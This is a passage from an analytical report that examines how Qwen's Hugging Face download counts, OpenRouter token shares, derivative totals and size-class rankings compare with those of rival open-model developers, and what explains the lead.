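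Qwen3.5 was harder for the tools to support because it combined a newer, more efficient way of processing long texts with the mixture-of-experts design. Even so, Qwen's page for the 397B model lists it as compatible with Hugging Face's Transformers library, vLLM, SGLang and KTransformers. A version in Dell's section of Hugging Face also names a Dell server that can run the model. For people who don't want to maintain their own setup, the Qwen team recommends Alibaba Cloud's paid service. The hosted version there, Qwen3.5-Plus, can process a million tokens at a time and has built-in tools.

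## What the three billion downloads count

Hugging Face publishes a download count for every public model on its Hub, and almost every comparison of Qwen with its rivals starts from those counts.

### How the Hub counts a download

The config.json file that the Hub counts by default is a small settings file describing a model's design. Software that loads a model normally requests this file before the much larger parameter files because it needs the design first. Hugging Face's default list of "query files" also includes config.yaml, hyperparams.yaml and meta.yaml. A library's developers can register a different file. For the nemo library, the Hub counts every file whose name ends in .nemo.

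Under this rule, a script that fetches only config.json from fifty models, perhaps to compare their designs, adds a download to each without receiving any parameters. But custom code that fetches only the parameter files adds nothing to the count, according to an answer in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* In an older thread, *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, a user asked why an unused private model already had about 11 downloads. The reply explained that Hugging Face's own hosted service loaded models in a way that raised the counter.

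The Hub counts each requested GGUF file separately because each one is complete in itself. A person who copies a whole repository containing eight quantised versions therefore adds eight downloads. According to Hugging Face, most people fetch only one file.

Hugging Face counts downloads more strictly for datasets than for models. It merges all the files that one IP address requests within five minutes into a single download, according to *Datasets Download Stats*. The same rule would remove some bursts of repeated requests from the model figures, but an hourly test would still add 24 downloads a day.

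The all-time totals can also fall from one day to the next. Contributors to the thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* discussed such falls in July 2026. One suggested treating them as corrections, but couldn't tell from outside the company whether they were deliberate.

### What raises and lowers the count

A software project that downloads Qwen3-0.6B again each time it tests a code change, forty times a day, adds about 1,200 downloads a month, while a bank that downloads the model once and copies it to 500 of its own servers adds only one.

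Other companies start extra servers when demand rises and download the model again on each one. These downloads reflect real use, but their number depends on how the companies set up their servers as well as on how many customers they have. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, are a newer source of automated requests. According to The AI Wire, Hugging Face's August report found that these agents now call the Hub directly. The AI Wire compares the traffic from different agents but doesn't report their combined share of the Hub's total.

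The clearest sign of automated traffic is the download count of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding model not made by Alibaba. By The AI Wire's figures, it was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months, three-quarters of the total for all Qwen models over the same period. That is about seven million downloads a day, which can't each represent a new user.

Repackaged copies reduce the original developer's download total. Longpre and colleagues' *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the wider model ecosystem, describes a growing layer of organisations that quantise, fine-tune and repackage the major base models.

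Hugging Face's Qwen total probably leaves out most downloads of the tens of thousands of community copies. TNW reports two totals for 2026, 2.045 billion and 2.061 billion "including every repository". If the larger figure covered the community copies, they would have had only 16 million downloads in total, which seems far too few. More likely, both figures cover little beyond Alibaba's own repositories.

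Interconnects calls downloads "a very noisy metric" but the best one available. They still show that programs request Qwen's files from the Hub far more often than Google's or Meta's, but nobody has published how many of Qwen's downloads are automated and how many are human.

### Six months or all time

Alibaba's wording supports eWeek and CCPIT's reading of the three billion downloads as a cumulative total, rather than Rai's reading of them as a six-month count. In a summary of its quarterly results published on 20 August, Alibaba (2026) stated that Qwen models had received more than three billion downloads globally "to date".

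Hugging Face recorded 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in the first seven months of 2026, an average of 292 million a month. If Alibaba's three billion covered only six months, at least 0.95 billion would have had to come from ModelScope and other sites. At its average rate, Hugging Face would have supplied about 1.75 billion in six months, leaving about 1.25 billion from other sites. Alibaba's results summary gives no ModelScope figure that could account for the difference.

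Three billion downloads in six months would also imply an all-time total of about four billion, since Qwen already had many downloads before then. It's hard to see why Alibaba would then tell its investors that the total to date was "more than 3 billion".

Reading the three billion as a cumulative total requires a starting figure, and two were circulating in January 2026. One was the Qwen team's 700 million, which China Daily (2026) reported on 13 January. Adding the 2.045 billion gives 2.745 billion. Other platforms and the first half of August would then have to account for the remaining 0.25 billion or so, which is easy to believe.

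But Alibaba (2026) also gave a higher figure for January in its March results summary, which put Qwen's cumulative downloads on Hugging Face at more than one billion as of 21 January. KrASIA's *Qwen tops global open-source models* reported the same number on 22 January. Adding 2.045 billion to one billion gives slightly more than three billion, although this counts the first three weeks of January twice.

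Qwen averaged about 9.6 million downloads a day on the Hub from January to July, so a rough estimate for the three weeks of overlap is 200 million. Subtracting that from the billion would leave about 0.8 billion downloads at the start of the year and 2.84 billion by the end of July. Another two weeks at the same rate would bring the total to 2.98 billion by 14 August, the day before the Bloomberg article. If January was slower than average, the overlap is smaller and the total slightly higher.

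Alibaba's three billion is almost certainly a cumulative total, and the Hub alone could account for nearly all of it. CCPIT's explanation that the total is higher because it includes ModelScope and other platforms therefore looks doubtful or at least incomplete. If ModelScope had added several hundred million downloads, the total should have been well above three billion by August, although "more than" three billion doesn't rule that out.

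TNW took the difference between the two figures as a sign that Alibaba's was inflated, and described Alibaba's figure as about a third larger than Hugging Face's. It is actually 47% larger, but most or all of the excess probably consists of downloads from before 2026. TNW is still right that the headlines overstated Qwen's margin, because they compared an all-time total for Qwen with 2026 totals for Google and Meta. That makes Qwen's downloads look about seven times Google's and thirteen times Meta's, instead of five and nine times.

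Lahiri traces the January figure of 700 million downloads to research that AIBase, a consultancy, published on 9 January using Hugging Face data. For the total to reach one billion by 21 January, Qwen would have needed about 25 million downloads a day, more than twice its average for the following months. It is much more likely that the two figures were counted differently, and *The ATOM Report* offers a plausible explanation of how.

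### The narrower count in the ATOM Report

Lambert and Brand built their own series of download figures because many small, specialised models, such as classifiers, can dominate the Hub's statistics without much effect on technical progress. Their list of about 1,500 text-producing models includes those that also accept images but excludes image generators and embedding models.

Hugging Face gave the researchers historical download figures for Qwen, Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek, Google and Microsoft, covering November 2023 to 10 July 2025. Since early July 2025, the researchers have also run a program that records the download total for every public model each day.

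Lambert and Brand filtered unusual spikes out of the older data using the interquartile range, which is the width of the band that contains the middle half of a model's daily counts. For example, if that band runs from 10,000 to 14,000 downloads, the range is 4,000. A filter set at 2.5 times the range above the top of the band would flag any day above 24,000. From August 2025 onwards, they add unfiltered monthly increases to the filtered total, so any spikes since then are still in the data. This may make recent growth look somewhat steeper than it was, for Qwen and for everyone else.

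By this count, Qwen passed Llama in August 2025. The September totals, which run to the end of August, give Qwen 325.4 million downloads and Llama 323.7 million. The margin was only half a percent, so a slightly different filter could have moved the date by some weeks. China Daily says only that Qwen had taken the lead by October.

By March 2026 Qwen had 942.1 million downloads, nearly twice Llama's 476.0 million. In February Qwen added 153.6 million, more than twice as many as eight other leading developers combined (71.2 million). Lambert and Brand caution that the launch of Qwen3.5 that month may exaggerate the gap, but they found that Qwen also led the other eight combined in December, with 87.5 million downloads to 61.3 million.

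The eight developers in the December comparison were Meta, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax. Google is missing, although Hugging Face counted more downloads for Google than for Meta in 2026. China Daily made the same comparison in January and called these eight the next most popular after Qwen, which is wrong if Google belongs among them.

The 700 million looks like Lambert and Brand's count, or one very similar to it. China Daily names the same eight companies for the same month, and the totals also match. Subtracting February's 153.6 million downloads from 942.1 million leaves 788.5 million at the end of January. If January had about as many downloads as December, the total at the start of the year was about 701 million. Adding the 700 million to Hugging Face's 2.045 billion therefore mixes a narrow count with a broad one, and the 0.25 billion left over is not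 good evidence of downloads from ModelScope.

The same estimate helps explain why the ATOM totals are so much lower than Alibaba's. Most of the difference between 942.1 million and three billion comes from the dates, since Lambert and Brand's figure stops at the end of February and Qwen's downloads grew quickly afterwards. But the dates can't explain the gap of a quarter on 21 January, when Alibaba reported more than one billion downloads and Lambert and Brand's total would have been about 760 million. Alibaba's embedding models probably account for some of that gap, because document-search software loads such models constantly, as the figures for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 suggest. The filter on the older data must also account for some of it.

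It is hard to tell how much the filter removed. Lambert and Brand give two totals, 2.04 billion and "over 3 billion", for all the models they track from every company. They don't explain the difference, and filtering is one possible reason. These totals are easy to confuse with the two August figures for Qwen alone, which happen to be almost the same.

| Qwen downloads | Source | What the figure covers | Period |
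|---|---|---|---|
| 700 million | China Daily, citing the Qwen team | The Hub, probably text-producing models only | To early January 2026 |
| More than 1 billion | Alibaba | The Hub | To 21 January 2026 |
| 942.1 million | Lambert and Brand | The Hub, text-producing models only | November 2023 to February 2026 |
| 2.045 billion | Hugging Face, in TNW | The Hub | January to July 2026 |
| More than 3 billion | Alibaba | "Globally", with no list of platforms | To August 2026 |

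Lambert and Brand's series is the best of these for following language models over time, because its scope is public and stays the same from month to month. Hugging Face's figures are better for comparing whole companies in 2026. Alibaba's three billion is a plausible running total, but no comparable total has been published for Google or Meta.

### Traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter counts tokens, so its figures reflect how much people use a model, which downloads can't show. In January 2026, Xiaomi's share on OpenRouter was close behind DeepSeek's because of MiMo-V2-Flash, which Xiaomi had released only the month before.

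Qwen3.6 Plus came first in an April 2026 ranking on OpenRouter with 6.27 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as the model in second place. The ranking listed it as free, along with a preview version of the same model in fifth place. Alibaba has generally used the Plus name for versions it hosts itself, so this traffic may not have involved open weights.

That lead didn't last. No Qwen model was in the top five in the week before the August announcement, according to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek暴涨570%登顶，MiniMax等八款国产模型排名齐跌*, or in a week in October, according to Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026). Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported none in the top four in late November. The latest figures, from 刘's *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (2026), run to 6 December.

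| Week ending (2026) | Total tokens | Most used models, with tokens where reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 August | 69 trillion | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (8.83 trillion), Tencent Hy3 (8.05 trillion) | DoNews |
| 11 October | 172 trillion | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (41 trillion), Z.ai GLM 5.3 Flash (12.2 trillion) | Chu |
| 22 November | 210 trillion | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (65 trillion), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (15.4 trillion) | Yicai Global |
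| 6 December | 235 trillion | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (85.9 trillion), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 刘 |

In the December week, DeepSeek's two leading models processed 42.2% of all tokens on the service. Seven of the top ten models were Chinese, from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Tencent, Moonshot and MiniMax, and three were American. Models outside the top ten processed about a third of the tokens, and that third included all of Qwen's traffic.

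刘 also reports each company's share of requests, which is a fairer measure for a family with many models because it adds them together. Qwen came sixth, behind DeepSeek (30.6%), OpenAI (21.4%), Google (17.6%), Z.ai and Anthropic. 刘 doesn't give Qwen's share, but it must have been below 6.7%. The four leading Chinese companies had 43.9% of requests between them, which leaves 13.3% for Z.ai, Qwen and one other company after subtracting DeepSeek's share, and Z.ai ranked above Qwen.

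Google had only a fifth of Qwen's downloads on the Hub in 2026 but clearly more requests on OpenRouter in December. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenRouter's figures for Google include its closed Gemini models, which nobody can download. Still, a company renting a model can choose from open or closed models, and Qwen is a mid-sized competitor in that market.

OpenRouter is also an imperfect measure of use. Yicai Global points out that OpenRouter's data leave out model companies' own APIs, cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that organisations run on their own machines. The data therefore exclude businesses that pay Alibaba Cloud directly for Qwen and people who run it on laptops, who are probably two of the largest groups of Qwen users. Customers of a service like OpenRouter can also switch models by changing one line of code, so a free offer or a price cut can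 shift a great deal of traffic within days.

Llama's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, in Lambert and Brand's data on the ten most used open models. It still gained another 152 million downloads on the Hub over the following six months. Changes in preference are easier to detect early in OpenRouter's data, while the Hub's figures better reflect which models people have already built into their software.

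### Likes and downloads

Anyone with a Hugging Face account can also like a model. According to The AI Wire, only one repository is among both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 most liked. Large new models gain likes in the weeks after their release, while small, stable models are downloaded for years. The embedding model with 1.55 billion downloads in seven months has 5,156 likes, about one for every 300,000 downloads.

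Automated traffic affects likes less than downloads, because test scripts don't click the like button. But people can like a model without using it, even one with two trillion parameters that they can't run. An engineer whose product has relied on a small Qwen model for two years may never have clicked like. Likes mostly measure how much attention a release attracted.

Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models in Lambert and Brand's lists date from 2022, and none from 2026. Qwen's popular models are newer, but their downloads also lag behind their release. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which Alibaba released in September 2024, had 175 million downloads by May 2026, the second most of any Qwen model in the lists. Some of Qwen's 2026 downloads on Hugging Face therefore come from choices developers made one or two years earlier.

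## Does the breadth of releases explain the downloads?

The breadth of Alibaba's releases does not explain Qwen's lead very well. A few small models account for most of Qwen's downloads, and some companies have released hundreds of models without coming close to its total. Breadth still seems to matter within the small sizes, where most downloads happen. Alibaba publishes several good models in each of these sizes, while many of its rivals publish few or none.

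### Downloads by size class

Lambert and Brand list the ten most downloaded language models in each of seven size classes, as of 23 May 2026. Together the 70 models have about 2.35 billion downloads. Qwen has 27 of the models, with about 1.32 billion downloads, or 56% of the total.

| Size class | Qwen models in the top ten | Qwen downloads (millions) | Qwen's share of the ten models' downloads | Most downloaded model |
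|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1B | 4 | 185.9 | 62% | Qwen3-0.6B |
| 1–5B | 7 | 681.4 | 81% | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct |
| 7–9B | 4 | 291.6 | 45% | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| 10–50B | 4 | 111.0 | 40% | gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) |
| 50–100B | 3 | 28.1 | 32% | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct |
| 100–250B | 4 | 15.4 | 20% | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) |
| Over 250B | 1 | 3.8 | 3% | DeepSeek-R1 |

Qwen is the only family with a model in every class, but models under 10 billion parameters account for 88% of its 1.32 billion downloads. Five models account for 54%: Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct (206.8 million), Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (175 million), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (133.8 million), Qwen3-0.6B (108 million) and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (89.4 million). Monthly downloads are also concentrated. In February 2026, six small models, out of 66 in the Qwen3 family, had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot,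 Nvidia and OpenAI combined (32.8 million).

Alibaba's eight listed models above 50 billion parameters have 47 million downloads, less than 4% of the total for all 27 of its listed models. DeepSeek has 76 million downloads in the same size range and Meta has 72 million, so Qwen would trail both if Alibaba had published only models of that size. Publishing small models is therefore the most important part of Alibaba's strategy, at least for the download count.

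It is less clear whether Alibaba needed so many models. If it had published only the most popular model in each of the seven classes, those models would have 510 million downloads, or 39% of the total. The actual loss of downloads would be smaller than this suggests, because many people would have used another Qwen model if their first choice hadn't existed. Even without that adjustment, the seven models come close to the 537 million downloads of all 16 Llama models in the lists.

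Qwen has about 2.5 times as many downloads as Llama in these lists. It has 1.7 times as many popular models, and they average about 1.5 times as many downloads each. The number of models therefore contributes slightly more to Qwen's lead than downloads per model.

The lists also contain some evidence that breadth across modalities helps explain the downloads. Eight of the 27 Qwen models, including the most popular, can read images as well as text. Together these eight have 399 million downloads, 30% of the total. Meta has one such model in the lists, with 17.9 million downloads.

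The lists omit the rest of Qwen's catalogue. Qwen probably had about 2.2 billion all-time downloads on the Hub by 23 May, assuming 0.8 billion at the start of the year and the average of 9.6 million a day after that. If so, the 27 listed models supplied about 60%, an average of 49 million downloads each. More than 400 others supplied the remaining 0.85 billion or so, an average of roughly two million each. The unlisted models aren't negligible as a group, although a few popular embedding models, which Lambert and Brand exclude, could account for much of their total.

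### Other developers' strategies

DeepSeek publishes a small number of very large models. It has 47% of downloads of models above 250 billion parameters, while Qwen has 44% of downloads of models below 10 billion, according to Lambert and Brand. Qwen's share counts for more in a download ranking because models below 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of all the downloads they track.

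DeepSeek does much better on measures that small models don't dominate. Its V3 and R1 models processed up to 75.6% of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter in June 2025. The stricter download count in *Economies of Open Intelligence* also puts it ahead. For that data, Hugging Face counts at most one download per user, per model, per day. The main analysis also excludes downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software often keeps loading them without anyone using them. For instance, the server program vLLM automatically downloads OPT-125M, a tiny old model, whenever its developers test their code.

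On this basis, DeepSeek's account had 9.6% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, about twice Qwen's 4.6%, despite its narrower catalogue. Google wasn't in the top ten, where the lowest share was 2.2%, so Qwen had at least twice Google's share. This measure is the closest available to a count of distinct users, and it suggests that repeated requests don't explain all of Qwen's lead over Google. But the data end in August 2025, before most of Qwen's growth. They also group downloads by the account that uploaded each model, so Qwen's share leaves out copies uploaded by large repackagers such as lmstudio-community, which had 16.4% of downloads.

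Moonshot and MiniMax publish mostly large models too. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, Hugging Face partly attributes this to quantisation tools, which now get large models onto local machines quickly, so a laboratory no longer has to start with small models and work up. Focusing on large models reduces Moonshot's downloads, but its models aren't unpopular for their size. Kimi K2.5 had 10.4 million downloads after 90 days, compared with 6.4 million for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B at the same age.

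Qwen's 55-fold lead over Moonshot must therefore come from the smaller sizes, but model size alone probably can't account for all of it. Hugging Face's spring report found that typical popular models with one to nine billion parameters had only about four times as many downloads as those above 100 billion. The May lists suggest a larger ratio, about 11 to 1 between the median models. At either ratio, a good part of the lead would have to come from Alibaba having many more models than Moonshot in the popular sizes.

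Releasing more models isn't enough to get more downloads. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 new models on the Hub in the first seven months of 2026, while Alibaba added at least 60 to its total between January and August. Yet Nvidia's language models had 30.7 million downloads from August 2025 to late March 2026, and Qwen had five times as many in February alone.

The likely reason is that Nvidia and AMD publish many models to show what their chips can do. 华尔街见闻 reports that AMD uploaded many converted versions of very large models but no original base model of that size. A version of someone else's model converted for an AMD processor is useful to people who own that processor, but it doesn't give a developer with an ordinary laptop anything new to choose from.

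Tencent fits the breadth argument less well. The AI Wire groups it with Alibaba as a company that covers the full range of sizes, but none of the 70 models in the May lists is Tencent's. Its models may need more time, since Tencent increased its number of releases eight- or ninefold in 2025, by Hugging Face's count, and popular small models often take a year or two to build up downloads.

Alibaba's own history supports the same conclusion. Qwen2 already ranged from 0.5B to 72B in mid-2024, but Qwen had only 7% of language-model downloads that July. This figure comes from *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), an analysis by The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site. It credits downloads to the original model, so a download of somebody's quantised Qwen counts for Qwen. Qwen's share rose to 29% in September 2025 and 51% in September 2026. A wide range of sizes evidently didn't produce a lead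 straight away, and only one model from the Qwen2 generation appears in the May lists.

### The Relative Adoption Metric

Download totals favour small models and old ones. Lambert and Brand's metric adjusts for both by dividing a model's downloads by those of the tenth most downloaded model of the same size class and age. They calculate it at seven ages, from 7 to 365 days. They use the tenth model instead of the average because one very popular model can raise the average for models with one to five billion parameters to about ten times the median.

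Qwen3.5-4B, for example, had 166,000 downloads after seven days. The tenth-place mark for its class was about 24,000, which gives a score of 6.97 before rounding. After 60 days, the model had 6.3 million downloads, 38 times as many, but its score had fallen to 4.09. The mark had risen even faster, to about 1.5 million, because successful small models typically get most of their downloads after launch.

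| Model | Size class | 7 days | 30 days | 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1–5B | 6.97 | 4.80 | 4.09 |
| DeepSeek OCR | 1–5B | 12.68 | 8.59 | 6.11 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 10–50B | 10.44 | 8.01 | 8.75 |
| Nemotron Nano 3 (Nvidia) | 10–50B | 2.11 | 1.76 | 2.07 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 100–250B | 7.38 | 7.27 | 6.71 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 100–250B | 19.19 | 13.09 | 13.68 |
| Nemotron Super 120B (Nvidia) | 100–250B | 16.96 | 14.94 | 10.96 |
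| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Over 250B | 4.22 | 10.10 | 5.74 |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | Over 250B | 5.93 | 20.21 | 9.07 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | Over 250B | 1.64 | 6.43 | 7.66 |

All four Qwen3.5 models had at least four times as many downloads as the tenth-placed model at every age in the table. No other developer in the comparison did this in four size classes. DeepSeek's small model for reading documents was popular, but its much larger V3.2 had fewer downloads than the tenth-placed model for at least 90 days. MiniMax M2.1 started with 4.16 times the tenth-placed model's downloads and dropped to 0.78 times by day 90.

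But a rival outscored Qwen in three of the four classes. The exception was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which Lambert and Brand call the clearest breakout of the generation. Alibaba has kept this size, and the new Qwen4 collection on Qwen's Hugging Face page includes Qwen4-35B-A3B. The scores suggest that being part of the Qwen family gives a new model of any size a good start, but that a company with one outstanding model can still lead a particular class.

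The scores probably favor models released in 2026, because many of the reference models date from 2023 and 2024, when fewer people used the Hub. Early scores can also be a poor guide to later downloads. DeepSeek V3.2 had 648,000 downloads after 90 days, but 16 million in the May lists.

Lambert and Brand also update the tenth-placed mark each quarter. In September 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 3.39 after seven days, with about 410,000 downloads, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, which now publishes the scores for new releases. GLM-5 had scored 5.93 with 362,000 downloads. If both models belong to the largest size class, the mark roughly doubled in a few months. A Qwen4 model could therefore have more downloads than its Qwen3.5 predecessor but a lower score.

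### Derivatives and Alibaba's figure of 300,000

The other half of the breadth argument is about the models people build from Qwen. In Hugging Face's August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, Qwen had 151,448 derivatives on the Hub, 2.6 times Meta's total and 4.7 times the number built on Llama specifically. Google had 82,506. According to 凤凰网, Qwen's total had passed 170,000 by the end of November. That means at least 150 new derivatives a day since August, compared with 180 to 210 earlier in the year. Growth may have slowed slightly or not at all, depending on how far past 170,000 the total was.

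Qwen's lead in derivatives is much smaller than its lead in downloads. It has 1.8 times as many derivatives as Google and 2.6 times as many as Meta, but about five times as many downloads as Google and nine times as many as Meta. The difference is partly because the derivative totals go back to the models' first releases, while the download totals cover only 2026.

New derivatives make a fairer comparison. By Lambert and Brand's count, Qwen's share of them rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share was 11% that month, and Google's has been around 10%. Qwen's lead of six or seven to one is much closer to the download figures. The count is also stricter than Hugging Face's, because it covers only derivatives of the language models on Lambert and Brand's list and leaves out those with five downloads or fewer, GGUF files and similar repackaged copies.

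Software now creates some of these models with little human involvement. 凤凰网 reports that programs identifying themselves as AI agents created about one in seven new repositories of all kinds on the Hub in September 2026. Automation therefore distorts the derivative count too, though less than it distorts the download count.

Alibaba publishes Qwen models in many sizes, but other people make most of the GGUF files, the converted copies that run on ordinary computers. According to The AI Wire, the Qwen team published 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, or about one in 500. A separate dataset lists only 9,564 quantised Qwen derivatives of all kinds, so the 28,531 figure probably includes conversions of other people's fine-tunes.

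Unsloth, an account that publishes quantised and ready-to-train copies of models, is the third-largest source of derivatives on the Hub after Qwen and Google, and many of its copies are of Qwen models. Developers who fine-tune one of these copies may list it as the base model instead of Alibaba's original, so the figure of 151,448 probably understates how much people build on Qwen.

The community's work makes Alibaba's catalogue look broader than what Alibaba itself released, and the company can't fully control that work. theCUBE Research advises model developers to publish official GGUF versions at launch, partly for security and partly to depend less on unofficial ones. But volunteers make GGUF versions of popular models anyway, which saves Alibaba the effort.

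*Alibabas Qwen wird zum weltweit meistheruntergeladenen offenen KI-Modell* (王, 2026), a German-language report, gives both Alibaba's figure of more than 300,000 derivatives and Hugging Face's figure of 151,448, and describes the smaller one as covering Hugging Face alone. The other half could be on ModelScope and similar sites.

A looser definition better explains most of the gap. In March, Hugging Face reported more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 counting every model that tags Qwen. Tags are labels on a model's page, and a model fine-tuned from Qwen may have a Qwen tag even if its developer left the base_model field blank. The looser count therefore includes models that the stricter one misses, and it can also include models with only a distant connection to Qwen.

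The looser count in March was about 1.8 times the stricter one. If that ratio still held in August, 151,448 derivatives would correspond to about 268,000 tagged models on Hugging Face, and only about 32,000 more from ModelScope would bring the total to 300,000. This is an estimate, since Alibaba doesn't appear to have published its method, but it means both totals can be correct. Only the smaller total, 151,448, is comparable with Google's 82,506.

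### Do derivatives bring in more downloads?

If derivatives attract new users, as theCUBE Research argues, Qwen's derivatives should have increased before its downloads did.

Qwen probably took the lead in derivatives before it took the lead in downloads. Lambert and Brand report that Qwen first became the most popular base for new derivatives in June 2024, although they attribute most of that month's spike to spam. The lasting rise began after Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024. From May 2025 onwards, Qwen had at least 40% of new derivatives every month, and it overtook Llama in total downloads in August 2025. Meta had followed the same order, taking the all-time lead in derivatives in the second half of 2024 and in downloads in early 2025.

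Total downloads change slowly, however, so Qwen must have been ahead of Llama in monthly downloads for some time before its total caught up. Monthly shares are a better test. In September 2025, Qwen had 29% of language-model downloads by The Stochastic Parrot's count, but it already had at least 40% of new derivatives. Although the two sources cover somewhat different sets of models, Qwen's share of derivatives still seems to have risen before its share of downloads.

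This doesn't prove that derivatives caused the downloads. A good new model would produce the same sequence even if derivatives had no effect on downloads, because developers can fine-tune it within days of its release, while the products they build may keep downloading it for years.

The effect of copies is easier to measure. In September 2026, 38% of Qwen's downloads in The Stochastic Parrot's count were of copies on other people's accounts. The site's figures imply about 450 million Qwen downloads that month, with 170 million from copies and 280 million from Alibaba's own repositories. The 280 million is close to the monthly average of 292 million that Hugging Face reported for January to July, which is some reason to trust the site's automated analysis.

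Copies therefore extend Qwen's reach by about 60%. But they mostly don't add to the totals in the August headlines, because their downloads are credited to whoever made the copies. A derivative can even compete with the original. DeepSeek trained a 32B Qwen model to imitate the reasoning of its own R1, and the result has 24.7 million downloads, more than the 22.2 million of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Lambert and Brand list it under DeepSeek.

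Adapters, by contrast, need the original model to work. The Hub has about 94,000 Qwen adapters. To account for half of Qwen's 292 million monthly downloads, each would have to cause an average of about 1,500 downloads of its base model every month. Most can't come close, since 85.6% of all models on the Hub have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, according to The AI Wire. A few very popular adapters could make up some of the difference, but derivatives probably have little direct effect on Alibaba's count. If the cycle matters, it must work mainly through familiarity, tutorials and software support, none of which the Hub records.

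Earlier leaders also lost their positions quickly, which a strongly self-reinforcing process should have prevented. Mistral had 57% of new derivatives in December 2023, with just two models. By February 2026, all European developers combined had 4%. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. Other accounts still repackage Mistral's models a lot, and these copies received 70% of the models' downloads in September 2026, but this hasn't restored Mistral's lead.

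Qwen's 69% is higher than either of those peaks, and its catalogue is much broader than Mistral's was, so its position may be more secure. But the cycle looks too weak to protect a company that stops releasing good models. Hugging Face found that engagement with a new model lasts about six weeks on average, and that organisations which stop improving their models tend to lose share quickly.

### Model quality, licences and Meta's stalled Llama line

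Interconnects argues that Chinese open models succeeded more because of their quality than their sizes or licences. Quality must be part of the explanation for Qwen too, since Qwen2 came in a wide range of sizes but didn't lead the market, and Qwen2.5 was the turning point. But Qwen2.5 added sizes as well as improving performance, so we can't tell from the timing how much each contributed.

Within the Qwen family, better models often have fewer downloads. By May 2026, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had averaged almost nine million downloads a month since its release, while Qwen3-1.7B, a newer and slightly larger model, had averaged three million. Many of the older model's downloads presumably come from software that someone set up once and hasn't changed. Quality may explain why developers first chose Qwen, but much of the current total depends on those earlier choices.

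Licences seem to matter less than the debate suggests. Alibaba usually uses Apache 2.0 but released some of its 3B models, including Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, under a more restrictive licence. These two have 89.4 million and 80 million downloads and rank third and fourth among models with one to five billion parameters. The licence evidently didn't deter many people from downloading them, although download counts don't show whether people used the models in products.

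Permissive licences also can't explain why Qwen is ahead of other Chinese developers, because 81% of the larger Chinese models that Hugging Face tracked in 2026 used Apache 2.0 or MIT. Such licences probably matter most for derivatives, since they give people a clear right to publish altered copies. But Llama reached its 44% share of derivatives under Meta's own licence, which has more conditions than Apache 2.0.

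Meta's decline may also have contributed, but Qwen didn't gain its downloads mainly by taking them from Llama. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the month Qwen3 came out, and Llama's adoption levelled off afterwards. According to The Stochastic Parrot, monthly downloads of models built on Meta's fell from 50.7 million in September 2025 to 40.8 million a year later, while the total for all developers grew 2.8-fold. Qwen's monthly downloads rose by roughly 360 million over the same period. Even if all the downloads Meta lost had gone to Qwen, they would account for only about 3% of that increase.

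Meta's absence could still have led developers to start new projects with Qwen instead of Llama. But they could also have chosen models from Google, which released Gemma 2 in July 2024 and Gemma 3 in March 2025, a schedule similar to Alibaba's. Lambert and Brand describe adoption of Google's models as stagnant compared with Qwen's.

Google's gemma-3-12b-it and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B are similar in size and came out about a month apart. In the May lists, they have almost the same number of downloads, 17.2 million and 17.1 million. If Qwen's quality, licence or reputation were decisive, Qwen3-14B should have been well ahead. Alibaba has three other models among the ten most downloaded in that size class, with 94 million downloads between them, while Google has no others.

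## Alibaba Cloud's distribution of Qwen in Southeast Asia and Africa

Alibaba Cloud has data centres in five Southeast Asian countries, and some companies there already use Qwen through it. In Africa it has no public cloud region of its own and works mainly through local partners. Most of the ways it sells Qwen add little or nothing to the Hub's download count, so cloud distribution probably explains little of Qwen's lead.

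### Three ways to get Qwen from Alibaba Cloud

The easiest way for a company to use Qwen is to pay by the token for API access through Model Studio, Alibaba Cloud's platform for building AI applications. The company doesn't need a graphics processor or staff who can run a model, and it pays little in months when it uses the API little. In May 2026, Alibaba Cloud launched a second platform, Qwen Cloud, at its first international Qwen conference, held in Singapore (Alibaba Cloud, 2026). Developers can use it through a website or a command line, and AI agents can call it directly. Both platforms also offer other companies' models, so a new customer may not use Qwen.

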